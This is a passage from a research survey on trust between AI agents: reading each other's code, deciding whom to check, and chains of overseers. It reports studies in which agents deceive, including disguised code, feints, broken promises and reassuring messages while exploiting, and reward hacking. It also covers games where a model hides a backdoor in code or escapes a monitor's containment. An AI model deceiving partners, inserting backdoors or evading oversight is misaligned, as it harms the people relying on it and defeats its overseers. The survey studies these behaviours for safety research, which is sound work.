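Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models understand programs of this kind. Their test, SPARC, uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. The strategies average 76 lines of code, and 85 of them involve chance. A model reads one strategy and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the correct answers by running each strategy against this opponent.

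Names and comments can reveal the answer, so the test has three versions. The first leaves the code unchanged. The masked version removes comments and replaces the strategy's name with a meaningless label. The obfuscated version also replaces the names of all functions and variables with random strings.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
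| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, answering at once | 81.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The best model, o4-mini, lost only about four points when the names became meaningless, so it must have mostly followed the program's logic.

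An accuracy of 88% is well above the 75% that makes honest vetting worthwhile in the purchasing deal. But the 88% is an average over strategies that nobody wrote to fool a reader. An opponent that can choose its program could pick one that the model misreads, perhaps every time.

Some of the errors may be due to chance rather than to the models. A strategy that defects at random with 5% probability in each round has about a 60% chance of never defecting in ten rounds, so the answer counted as correct depends partly on luck. The models were in fact less accurate on strategies that involve randomness.

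The SPARC question is also narrow. The right answer is "yes" for tit for tat, a program that cooperates with everybody, and one that waits until the eleventh round to defect. Because the opponent always cooperates, the model never has to predict what a program will do when it is reading the model's own program. Running a strategy for ten rounds answers the question more reliably than reading the strategy does.

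### Rewriting programs after seeing the opponent's

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents write programs for each other to read. Both agents ran on Kimi-K2, an open-weight model. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, both agents submitted a new Python program, and the two programs played a game. Before writing, an agent saw its opponent's program from the previous stage and the results so far. It described its strategy in words and then turned the description into code.

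The program also received the opponent's current code while it ran. Inspection could therefore happen both between stages, when the model read the opponent's old program, and during play, when the model's own program could read the new one.

Each agent had one of three instructions. Cooperative agents were to maximize their score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves. Payoff maximizers were only to maximize their score. Deceptive agents were to maximize their score and could mislead the opponent, including through how they wrote their code.

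One game was ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so each player earned 30 points per stage if both always cooperated and 10 if both always defected. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid that always holds one coin of each player's colour. A player gains 1 point for taking either coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each experiment had ten independent runs.

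All three types earned the most against cooperative agents. Payoff maximizers did best in the Coin Game, but results in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the pairing. Payoff maximizers and deceptive agents both exploited cooperative agents, but only moderately. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit a weakness, and only they wrote many feints, which are programs designed mainly to mislead. Payoff maximizers mixed exploitation with defence. After the first stage, more than 90% of programs showed a reaction to the opponent's previous one, so the models were using what they read.

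The count of feints is less certain, because GPT-4o also received the agents' private descriptions of their strategies and may have counted deception that an agent planned but did not carry out. In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent identified that its opponent followed a fixed rule for choosing coins. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and disguise this calculation as a simpler rule. The finished program made the calculation but left out most of the disguise.

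Programs used the opponent's current code most in the first stage, when they had no earlier results to draw on. Later programs used it much less and relied on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, because variants of tit for tat worked well and were hard to exploit. In the Coin Game, they grew more complex until the last stage.

This makes it hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from inspection. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation without reading any code, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not run the same games with the code hidden. The purchasing agents meet only once, so they couldn't rely on past moves as these programs did.

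A smaller experiment tried to get models to cooperate when their code was similar. Without agreeing on a design, two DeepSeek-V3 agents each wrote a program that would compare the other program's text with its own. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, a marked improvement on CliqueBot's exact matching. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Those suggestions alone could have produced most of the cooperation.

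### Which agents would spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then applied replicator dynamics to the three types, using the average payoffs from each pairing. In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, and the starting mixture determined which emerged.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write as a program, whereas playing the Coin Game well requires reasoning about positions and timing. If so, the result depends partly on how well Kimi-K2 writes code. The types are also instructions rather than fixed behaviours, so agents in a stable "deceptive" population may not deceive each other much.

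### Newer models and disclosed strategies

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and did compare disclosed with hidden strategies. Language models wrote complete programs for 20 computer-generated betting games, and other models played against those programs. In some matches, the opposing model received a step-by-step account of the program's moves along with the rules.

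Disclosure was worth an average of 0.72 chips a game. For five games, Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate the best possible reply, so they scored each model from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 with the strategy hidden to 1.02 with it disclosed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.71 to 1.01. Sampling error can push scores above 1. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, scored 0.53 in both conditions.

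So the stronger models could make nearly perfect use of a strategy they had read. But the programs could not read the models, and one side's gain was the other's loss. If such a model can read an agent's program, the agent needs a program that is safe to reveal.

Glass tested strategies that respond to each other, but wrote them in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with the other or takes it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

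The winner, Mirror, shares exactly when the recipient would share with it. It scored 59.1, against 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. The payoffs favoured cooperation more than those in the purchasing deal, because sharing gave the recipient about five times what the dictator gave up, compared with twice in the deal.

The regress problem recurs when two Mirrors meet, because their instructions allow both to share or both to take. Claude Opus 4.6 decided that copies of Mirror would share with each other, reasoning that reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat are cooperative by nature. Glass notes that this choice comes from the model interpreting the strategies, not from the strategies themselves. With DupocBot or ε-grounded FairBot, by contrast, the program's own rules lead to cooperation.

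If two firms each used their own interpreter, the two interpreters would therefore need to make the same choice. Such agreement seems likely, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. Their disagreements concerned strategies that depend on how the other player treats third parties.

Such strategies can also clash when everyone reads them correctly. One of the nine refuses to share with players who are generous to defectors. Another refuses to share with anyone who would take from an unconditional cooperator. These two take from each other, even though both reward cooperation and punish defection.

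### Learning by revising code

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* presents a learning method based on reading code. Each policy is a Python function that takes the history of the game and returns a probability for each action. A language model, o4-mini, reads the other agent's function and writes one in response. Learning changes the model's prompt, while its parameters stay fixed.

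1. One agent's program stays fixed while the other agent's model reads it and writes a reply.
2. The new program runs in a test environment. If it crashes, the error message goes back to the model.
3. If it works, the two programs play several games, and the model receives a record of the moves and rewards.
4. A tool called TextGrad turns this feedback into written criticism and uses it to improve the prompt. The model then tries again.
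5. After a set number of attempts, the agents swap roles. At the end, the method keeps whichever pair of programs earned the highest combined reward.

The agents played three one-move games and a foraging game, and in all of them they did best by working together. The Climbing Game is the hardest of the one-move games because agents that fail to coordinate can receive a very low payoff. Each cell shows the payoff that both agents receive.

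| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents quickly reached the best outcome in all three games, including a combined payoff of 22 in the Climbing Game and 6 in the simplest game. But reading each other's code may have contributed little to this. In the Climbing Game, if B always plays 2, A's best reply is also 2, so two agents that only respond to each other's programs would stay at 7 each. To reach 11 each, at least one agent probably had to pick the best outcome from the payoff table, which it could do without seeing the other's program.

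In the foraging game, two agents on a five-by-five grid must stand next to a piece of food and pick it up together. Some episodes came close to the best observed score of about 0.554, but the average score fluctuated and fell in the later stages. The method kept the programs from step 16.

The paper doesn't compare its method with any baselines. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a similar method in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the programs it had written so far and wrote new ones to beat them. Hennes and colleagues tested each method against 43 programs, most of them from past competitions, and scored it by its average winnings minus its worst loss. The best version scored 122. When the model saw only descriptions of its opponents' programs, the score fell to 68, and a neural network trained by conventional reinforcement learning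 scored −532. A language model that simply predicted the opponent's next move, without writing any code, scored 126, so writing policies as code didn't make them stronger, though it did make them readable.

Neither method tests trust, because the agents had no reason to cheat each other in the first and no reason to cooperate in the second. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* justifies complete disclosure only for fully cooperative tasks, or for opponents that train against themselves.

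Its finished programs also don't read each other. In the Climbing Game, both play 1 whatever the other's code contains. In the purchasing deal, the best reply to a program that ignores its opponent's code is to fake the report, so two agents that learned this way would probably end up defecting, like Hutter's naive learners. To avoid this, the model would have to write programs that take the other's code as input, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents could.

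### Code that misleads its reader

Language models seem more vulnerable to misleading names, which give false clues, than to random names like those in SPARC, which only remove clues. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names led models to make more high-confidence errors. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that changing names made models worse at predicting a program's output, partly because familiar names had helped them recall memorized outputs.

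A confident misreading is particularly damaging to trust because the reader has no reason to check further. A proof search like DupocBot's doesn't have this weakness, since names play no part in the logic. Running the program also avoids it.

### Whether the code describes the agent

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, the program an opponent reads is the one that plays. But the opponent can't read the policy of the model that writes the programs, because that policy is in the model's weights. A model that writes a cooperative program at one stage can therefore write an uncooperative one at the next.

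The gap is wider for an agent that acts directly through its neural network. Such an agent could describe its policy in a program or in prose, but none of these experiments tests whether the description would match what the agent does.

Related experiments give some reason for doubt. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), the model Qwen made 143 explicit promises during a game about contributing to a group and broke 13.3% of them. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) found that deceptive agents sent reassuring messages while continuing to exploit their partners. These experiments involved promises and messages rather than code, but a program that does not control the agent is also just a statement about what the agent will do.

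The two firms could close part of the gap by having each agent write a program that decides whether to go ahead with the deal. This would work for a simple choice such as whether to vet. But vetting twenty suppliers takes judgement, and the firms would probably still leave that to the model. To trust the model's judgement, they would have to study the model directly, and Glass warns that a system studied this way may be optimizing for how it appears in the tests.

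## Experiments in which agents decide whom to check

An agent that can't read another's program can still check the other's work. One check reveals little about the next piece of work, so the agent has to build a record and decide when it is good enough to check less often. The population models used fixed strategies, such as TUC, to make this decision. In the experiments below, language models and reinforcement learners make it themselves.

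### A game in which checking costs coins and trust can kill

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how much language models check their teammates in an escape-room game. Four agents each hold one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when one of them submits a password made of all four answers. Each agent sees only its own puzzle. For the other puzzles, it sees which agents back an answer but not the answer itself.

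Each agent starts with four coins and takes one of three actions per round:

- **Verify.** The agent pays one coin to see another's puzzle and solves it. If its answer matches the existing one, its name joins the list of backers. If not, a rival answer appears.
- **Volunteer.** The agent submits a password. A correct one frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer.
- **Pass.** The agent does nothing.

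If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one living agent at random. An agent that escapes scores the coins it has left, and every other agent scores zero.

A, B and C run on the model under test. D follows a script that determines which games it gets wrong. The others aren't told when D is wrong, so they find out only when a check produces a different answer or a volunteer dies.

Chen ran each model both with and without a memory, which is a running summary that an agent carries from game to game. An agent without memory starts each game knowing nothing about its teammates, so its rate of checking shows the model's ordinary caution. Chen counts a fall below that baseline as trust. Comparing raw counts would be misleading, because some models check three times as much as others before they know anything about their partners.

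The table covers only games in which D's answer was right.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With memory, D always right | With memory, D wrong in game 1 | Share of checks aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D after the game 1 failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
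| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable partner, the four larger models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checking by 41%, though the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked.

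To test what happens when trust is broken, Chen had D answer correctly for three games and then fail in games 4 and 5. Opus went from 1.33 checks a game to 2.51, and Sonnet from 2.20 to 2.87, but both still checked only about half as much as they checked strangers. A failure in the first game, before trust had formed, kept Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from reducing their checking as much as they otherwise would have. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as much as if it had no memory.

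After D failed, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro devoted a much larger share of their checks to it. Opus and Sonnet still devoted only about a quarter of theirs to D, so they checked teammates that had never made a mistake about as often.

Agents checked D less as it kept answering correctly, but most models were still checking it more than they would a perfect partner when the run ended at game 11. The spacing of failures mattered more than their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, but 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5, even though the last failure was more recent. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests the difference arises because agents describe D as unreliable in their summaries after two adjacent failures, but rarely after two scattered ones.

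### Trust or thrift

An agent that checks less may simply have learned that checks cost coins. Chen replies that an agent that was only saving coins would check less whatever D did, whereas these models responded to D's record. The best test of this compares the two conditions with memory. Agents can learn the price of checking equally well in both, but the conditions differ in D's first answer. A single wrong first answer nearly tripled GPT-5.1's later checking and more than quadrupled Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which saving coins alone can't explain.

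Sonnet is harder to interpret. It made 2.20 checks a game with a perfect partner, 2.19 with one that had failed at the start, and 2.15 after three early failures. Judged by the number of checks, Chen's main measure, Sonnet looks much like an agent that had learned to save money. But after two early failures by D, it directed more of its checks at D without increasing the total.

The totals also give little information about D in particular. Multiplying them by D's share gives a rough count of the checks aimed at D. For GPT-5.1, this count falls from about 0.20 a game without memory to 0.06 with a perfect partner, while the total falls by 2.38. Checks of D account for about three tenths of the fall for Opus, and less for the other two large models. Most of the fall is therefore in checks of A, B and C, which were copies of the same model and whose reliability Chen did not vary. One Opus agent's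 stated reason was that earlier games "have established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern", which describes the team as a whole rather than one partner.

The experiment supports the claim that trust depends on a partner's record, at least for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus, but much of that trust is in the group. The samples are small, with five runs per model for the perfect partner and ten for each pattern of failures. A stronger test would vary what an agent gives up to make a check while keeping D's record the same, and would also vary the records of A, B and C.

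### What a check is worth

We can estimate from the game's payoffs when an agent should check D. Suppose an agent has four coins, is confident of the other answers, and thinks D is wrong with probability q. If it volunteers at once, it expects 4(1 − q) coins. If it checks D first, it can correct any error and finish with 3, so checking gives a higher expected number of coins only when q is above 1/4. But checking also means waiting a round. If nobody else volunteers in that round, the agent has a one in four chance of elimination, which lowers the expected number of coins from checking to 2.25 and raises the threshold for q to about 0.44.

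One simple way to estimate q is the beta reputation system. After f failures and s successes, it puts the chance of another failure at

(f + 1)/(f + s + 2).

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts this system for language models that negotiate with one another repeatedly. It represents trust as a score that carries over to the next negotiation, whereas Chen infers trust from what an agent pays.

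With the threshold of 1/4, an agent using the formula would stop checking a partner with a clean record after three games. A partner that failed in the first game would need six good games before the agent stopped checking, and one with two failures would need nine. Chen compares the slow recovery of trust to the human tendency to give bad impressions more weight than good ones, but simple counting also makes trust slower to recover than to form. Counting can't explain the effect of spacing, because the formula gives the same estimate whatever order the failures come in.

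Gemini 2.5 Flash never stopped checking. In the runs where D sometimes failed, it made 5.61 checks a game and survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Random elimination, the penalty for indecision when nobody volunteers, caused 99% of Gemini's deaths, and wrong passwords caused the other 1%. Even with a perfect partner, Gemini averaged 0.86 coins out of a possible 4, while GPT-5.1 averaged 3.80.

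This is good evidence that constant checking can be dangerous when delay is dangerous, but the game's design favors that result. Indecision caused most deaths for every model, including 68% of GPT-5.1's. A volunteer also takes all the risk and gets no extra reward, so an agent may hold back in the hope that a teammate will go first. Flash may have hesitated because it distrusted its teammates, or kept checking because it was reluctant to volunteer. Among the other models, no policy was best in every condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 when D was perfect, with 3.79 coins, but fell to 1.92 after two early failures. Sonnet fell from 3.08 to 2.71.

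*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested newer models on 324 scenarios where the best decision can be calculated exactly. In each scenario, a model decides three times whether to rely on a partner, test it, help it or work around it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 96.9% of scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3%.

Many of the errors were needless tests. In 32 scenarios where testing nobody was best, Sonnet 5 bought a test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. The seven models together bought 108 such tests, 61 of which would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, also made the opposite error, skipping 8 of 42 tests that were worth their price.

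An agent can also learn about a partner without checking it, by giving it a job whose outcome will be informative. Chu and Huang compared seven tasks in which this was the best first move with seven matching tasks in which the best move was to pay for an audit. Sonnet 5 bought the audit every time but never assigned work in the informative way. They conclude that how often an agent checks is a poor measure of whether its trust is well calibrated. Chen's baseline controls for a model's usual caution, but it doesn't show whether the checks a model gave up were worth making.

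### Learning whom to believe

The models in both studies had whatever habits they had learned in earlier training. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach agents whom to trust.

An early example is *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022), in which agents on a grid each hold a 0 or a 1, and 1 is correct. In every round, an agent picks at random from its own value and those of the neighbours it trusts. Faulty agents always send 0. The others use Q-learning to decide which neighbours to trust, and more of them ended up with the correct value than when agents trusted all their neighbours. But they also distrusted many reliable neighbours, and trust was often one-sided. The reward may partly explain this. As the paper defines it, an agent gets +1 only if it and all its neighbours hold a 1, so an agent beside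 a faulty one gets −1 whatever it does.

Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, treated trust as a bandit problem, named after slot machines whose payouts a gambler has to discover by playing. Several learners practise the same task separately and ask one another what they would do. The payouts change over time because the advisers are learning too. A learner follows peer j with a probability proportional to e^(v/τ), where v is its trust in j and the temperature τ controls how much it experiments. In one version, it then updates its trust by

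v ← (1 − α)v + αω,

where ω is the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the resulting situation. Derstroff and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the latest advice counts for almost everything.

The learners ignored an adviser that always steered them away from the goal. When all the peers were honest, trust added little compared with following randomly chosen advice. On four simulated movement tasks, the average normalised score was 59.7 for learning alone, 65.0 for random advice, and 67.1 for the main trust-based version. In the larger of two navigation tasks, random advice scored higher than trust, 69 to 58.

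### Training a model to use a peer's history

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models that can consult their peers' past answers. They first tested whether ordinary training, which rewards only a correct final answer, teaches a model to use this history. A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, received five earlier questions with the answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and then a new question with both peers' answers and reasoning. After training, it answered 86.5% of mathematics questions correctly.

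Zhou and colleagues then swapped the peers' roles, so that the one with the good record was wrong. A model that trusted the record should have done much worse, but accuracy fell only to 81.1%. The model had learned to pick the more convincing answer and mostly ignored who gave it. When both peers were wrong, accuracy dropped to 48.7%, so the model also had trouble rejecting an error they shared.

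Their remedy splits the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the history. It writes a profile of each peer and names the most reliable one.
2. The model sees these profiles, the new question and the peers' current answers, and gives its own answer.

An auxiliary reward of 1 goes to the first stage if the model names the right peer. The second stage still earns its reward for a correct answer. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 3B:

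| Training | Mathematics, peers' answers only | Mathematics, answers and reasoning | Coding, peers' answers only | Coding, answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, reward for the final answer | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| One stage, with the auxiliary reward added | 62.2% | 75.7% | 55.4% | 82.4% |
| Two stages, reward for the final answer | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, with the auxiliary reward added | 81.1% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

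The auxiliary reward did harm when the model could see the current answers while judging its peers. The model then used clues in those answers to guess which peer was reliable and learned little from the record, which is a case of reward hacking. Hiding the current answers prevented this.

Harder tests used four peers, three of which gave plausible but wrong answers. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 4B scored 70.0% when it combined its peers' answers without any history, and 82.2% with both stages and the auxiliary reward. A model about eight times larger scored 75.6% on the same untrained baseline. On the science benchmark GPQA, Qwen 3 4B improved from 47.5% to 67.5%. Qwen 3 8B gained much less, rising from 45% to 50% on GPQA, which was no better than it did alone. Large models benefited from the two stages without extra training, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 90% to 100%.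 The GPQA test had only 40 questions, so that gain is four answers.

Models that used the two stages did rely on the record. When the previously reliable peer began giving wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. This drop shows that the method works, but also that a peer could exploit it as TUD exploits TUC, by answering honestly until others trust it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the danger of relying too much on a peer that later fails. Their training also requires someone to know which peer is reliable in order to award the auxiliary reward.

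### How far the checking goes

The agents in the last three studies choose whom to believe, but none of them can inspect how another agent reached its judgement of its peers. In Fung and colleagues' grid, an agent cannot see whom its neighbours trust. Derstroff and colleagues' learners can pool their ratings of advisers in a leaderboard, but nobody checks whether the ratings are honest. The peers in Zhou and colleagues' tests only answer questions.

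Chen's agents get slightly further. If C verifies D's puzzle and agrees with the answer, A sees C's name beside it and can save a coin by relying on C's check. A can't inspect that check and doesn't need to, because the game adds C's name only if C has really solved the puzzle. Agents can make arithmetic mistakes but can't pretend to have checked. D follows its script regardless of how closely the others inspect it.

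### An experiment on checking the checkers

Chen's game would become recursive if an agent could endorse an answer for free without opening the puzzle, and another agent could pay to find out whether the endorser had opened it. This inspection would have to cost less than solving the puzzle again or reveal something about many checks at once. For example, A might pay half a coin to see which of C's last ten endorsements rested on real checks. Otherwise, A would do better to verify D's answer directly.

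The crucial comparison would use two scripted partners that always solve their own puzzles correctly, one of which verifies answers before endorsing them while the other endorses everything. An agent that tracks only how well its partners solve puzzles would trust them equally. An agent that had learned to judge how well they check would accept the first partner's endorsements and recheck the other's. Some of the answers given to the partners to endorse would have to be deliberately wrong, as in Rahman's contract, because careless endorsement does no visible harm when every answer is right.

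All the agents would then learn by reinforcement, and each could see how often the others inspected it. Agents in a control group would be inspected at the same rate but could not choose whom to inspect, which would separate the effect of inspection from the effect of that choice. The main results would be whether false endorsements became rarer and whether the agents learned to overlook one another's false endorsements.

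No study published by early December 2026 seems to have run this experiment, but several include parts of it. In *DeepFact* (2026), three agents checked factual claims, and each then reviewed another's verdicts against its own. In every pairing, the verdicts were more accurate after review, even when a weaker agent reviewed a stronger one. The agents therefore checked each other's checking, but the researchers assigned the reviews. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) trains a model that finds faults in images. A separate meta-verifier judges the model's explanations, and that judgement becomes part of the model's reward. The model therefore learns from having its checking inspected, but it can't inspect the meta-verifier.

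In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a solver together with an auditor that chooses whether to check its work. The solver writes code or declines, and the auditor either writes a test meant to break the code or lets it pass. As in the inspection game, a heavier penalty for the solver gives the auditor less reason to check, so a controller keeps switching among eight reward schemes to find one that works. Wrong code fell from 62% of samples to 29% with the controller, but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. Each method had only one training run, and on a new set of problems the solver avoided errors partly by declining more often. The auditor was judged using tests with known results, so no other agent had to check it.

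The closest design is *PROVE* (2026), in which two agents with a shared policy learn by reinforcement over a series of tasks. Each solves its own task, exchanges messages with the other, and accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow it to accept only if it has received the complete log of how the other did the work. In some episodes the log can't be sent, and if both agents accept anyway, the episode counts as collusion. A fixed rule checks each acceptance by comparing the messages with the log. Neither agent decides whether to inspect the other's checking.

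The rule also establishes only that the log arrived, not that the agent used it. In *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), auditors traced faults through a simulated six-step supply chain. An agent at each step filed a report with its observations and, if it raised an alarm, the step it suspected. When the agents were GPT-4.1 mini, no report named the true source in about 60% of cases. In those cases, the auditor found the source only 4.1% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. When given the original documents instead of the reports, it found the source 60.3% of the time.

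Deleting only the line that named a suspect raised the 4.1% to 45.2%. It also lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% in cases where some agent had named the true source, so a checker's conclusion is worth passing on if the checker is reliable enough. In the missing experiment, the researchers would therefore have to record which puzzles an agent opened and also change an answer from right to wrong to see whether the agent's endorsement changed.

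## Studies of chains of overseers

Chains of overseers, which end in a person or another judge that everyone accepts, matter because AI systems increasingly produce work that people can't easily judge themselves. Someone who uses a second AI system to judge that work needs a reason to trust the second system's judgement.

### Assistants that help to judge other assistants

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early plan of this kind, called recursive reward modeling. In ordinary reward modeling, a person scores an agent's results, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the scores. The agent then learns by reinforcement, with the predicted scores as its reward. This works if the person can judge the results, which is often easier than producing them. But someone training an agent to write fantasy novels would have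 to read every draft.

The recursive version trains assistants to help with the judging. For the novel, the chain might look like this:

1. Agent A₁ learns to find every passage about a given character. The person can check this unaided.
2. Agent A₂ learns to summarise how each character develops. The person scores its summaries with the help of the passages that A₁ finds.
3. Agent A₃ learns to write novels. The person scores them with the help of A₂'s summaries.

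In general, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the person judge agent Aₖ, and Aₖ₋₁'s task has to be easier than Aₖ's.

At every link after the first, the person has to trust an earlier agent. The person relies on A₂'s summary instead of reading the novel, and relied on A₁'s passages when training A₂. If A₁ tends to overlook dull passages, A₂ can leave them out of its summaries without losing reward, and A₃ can fill its novels with them. Leike and colleagues warn that if nobody assesses some aspect of the work, the next agent may push it in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the judging and another look for gaps in the proposal. As the chain grows, the person relies on the assistants for a larger share of the judging.

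Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes lower down would cause larger ones higher up. They hoped that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, could dampen errors. They also reproduced a cautionary result from Atari games, in which an agent trained against a reward model that had stopped learning. The predicted score kept rising while the real score fell sharply, because the agent had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

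### How errors accumulate

Suppose a chain has five links, each of which does its job 95% of the time. If the links fail independently, the whole chain works 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%. With ten links this falls to 60%. For a five-link chain to work 95% of the time, each link would have to work about 99% of the time.

The links don't fail independently when they share a weakness, as they may if they all run on the same base model. If five links each fail 5% of the time, and always on the same cases, the chain works 95% of the time. If no two ever fail together, it works only 75% of the time. Overlapping failures therefore help a chain in which every link has to work, but they hurt when several overseers check the same work and one catch is enough. Five independent checks that each miss 5% of faults would together miss about one in three million, but five checks that all miss the same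 faults still miss 5%.

Multiplying the links' success rates is exact, even if the links aren't independent, when each rate is for cases where all the earlier links worked. But the rates have to hold for the work the chain will face. An agent that learns from its overseer's scores will tend to find the 5% of cases that the overseer gets wrong, as the Atari agent did. A chain can, however, do better than the product if later links repair earlier mistakes.

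### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate the success rate of each link from experiments. They had language models play four games between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

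1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

which is 50% when they are equal and 9% when the Guard is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was able enough to play, then rise in a straight line and level off once it played perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern. The last column below gives the estimated success rate of oversight when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

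| Game | Guard | Houdini | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers who try to vote out a hidden killer | The killer | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge who picks the right answer | Two debaters who defend opposite answers | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer who looks for a hidden fault in a program | A programmer who inserts one that passes the program's tests | Houdini | 10.0% |
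| Wargames | A monitor who tries to contain an AI system in a simulated company | The AI system, which tries to escape | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The strongest model Engels and colleagues tested was only 274 points above the weakest, so they did not test a 400-point gap. The models they tested are also far behind current ones. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis did better because more of their hidden faults worked, not because the faults were harder to spot.

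The success rates assume the best number of links for each game. A chain with n links divides the gap into n equal steps. The first Guard oversees a slightly more able model, which becomes the next Guard if the oversight succeeds, and so on. If general ability raises both ratings equally, the whole chain succeeds with probability

P(n) = [1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400)]⁻ⁿ,

where g is the total gap in ability and a is the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal ability.

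When g = 800 and a = 600, a single link succeeds 24% of the time, two links 58%, and four links 68%, the highest rate for any number of links. With 20 links, the rate falls to 46%. Each added link makes every contest easier for the Guard but adds another contest that the Guard could lose. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, one link is best, although it succeeds only about 1% of the time when g = 800.

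With the lines fitted to the real games, the best number of links grows with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two links are best over a middle range of gaps, but a single link is best for larger gaps because Houdinis improve faster than Guards.

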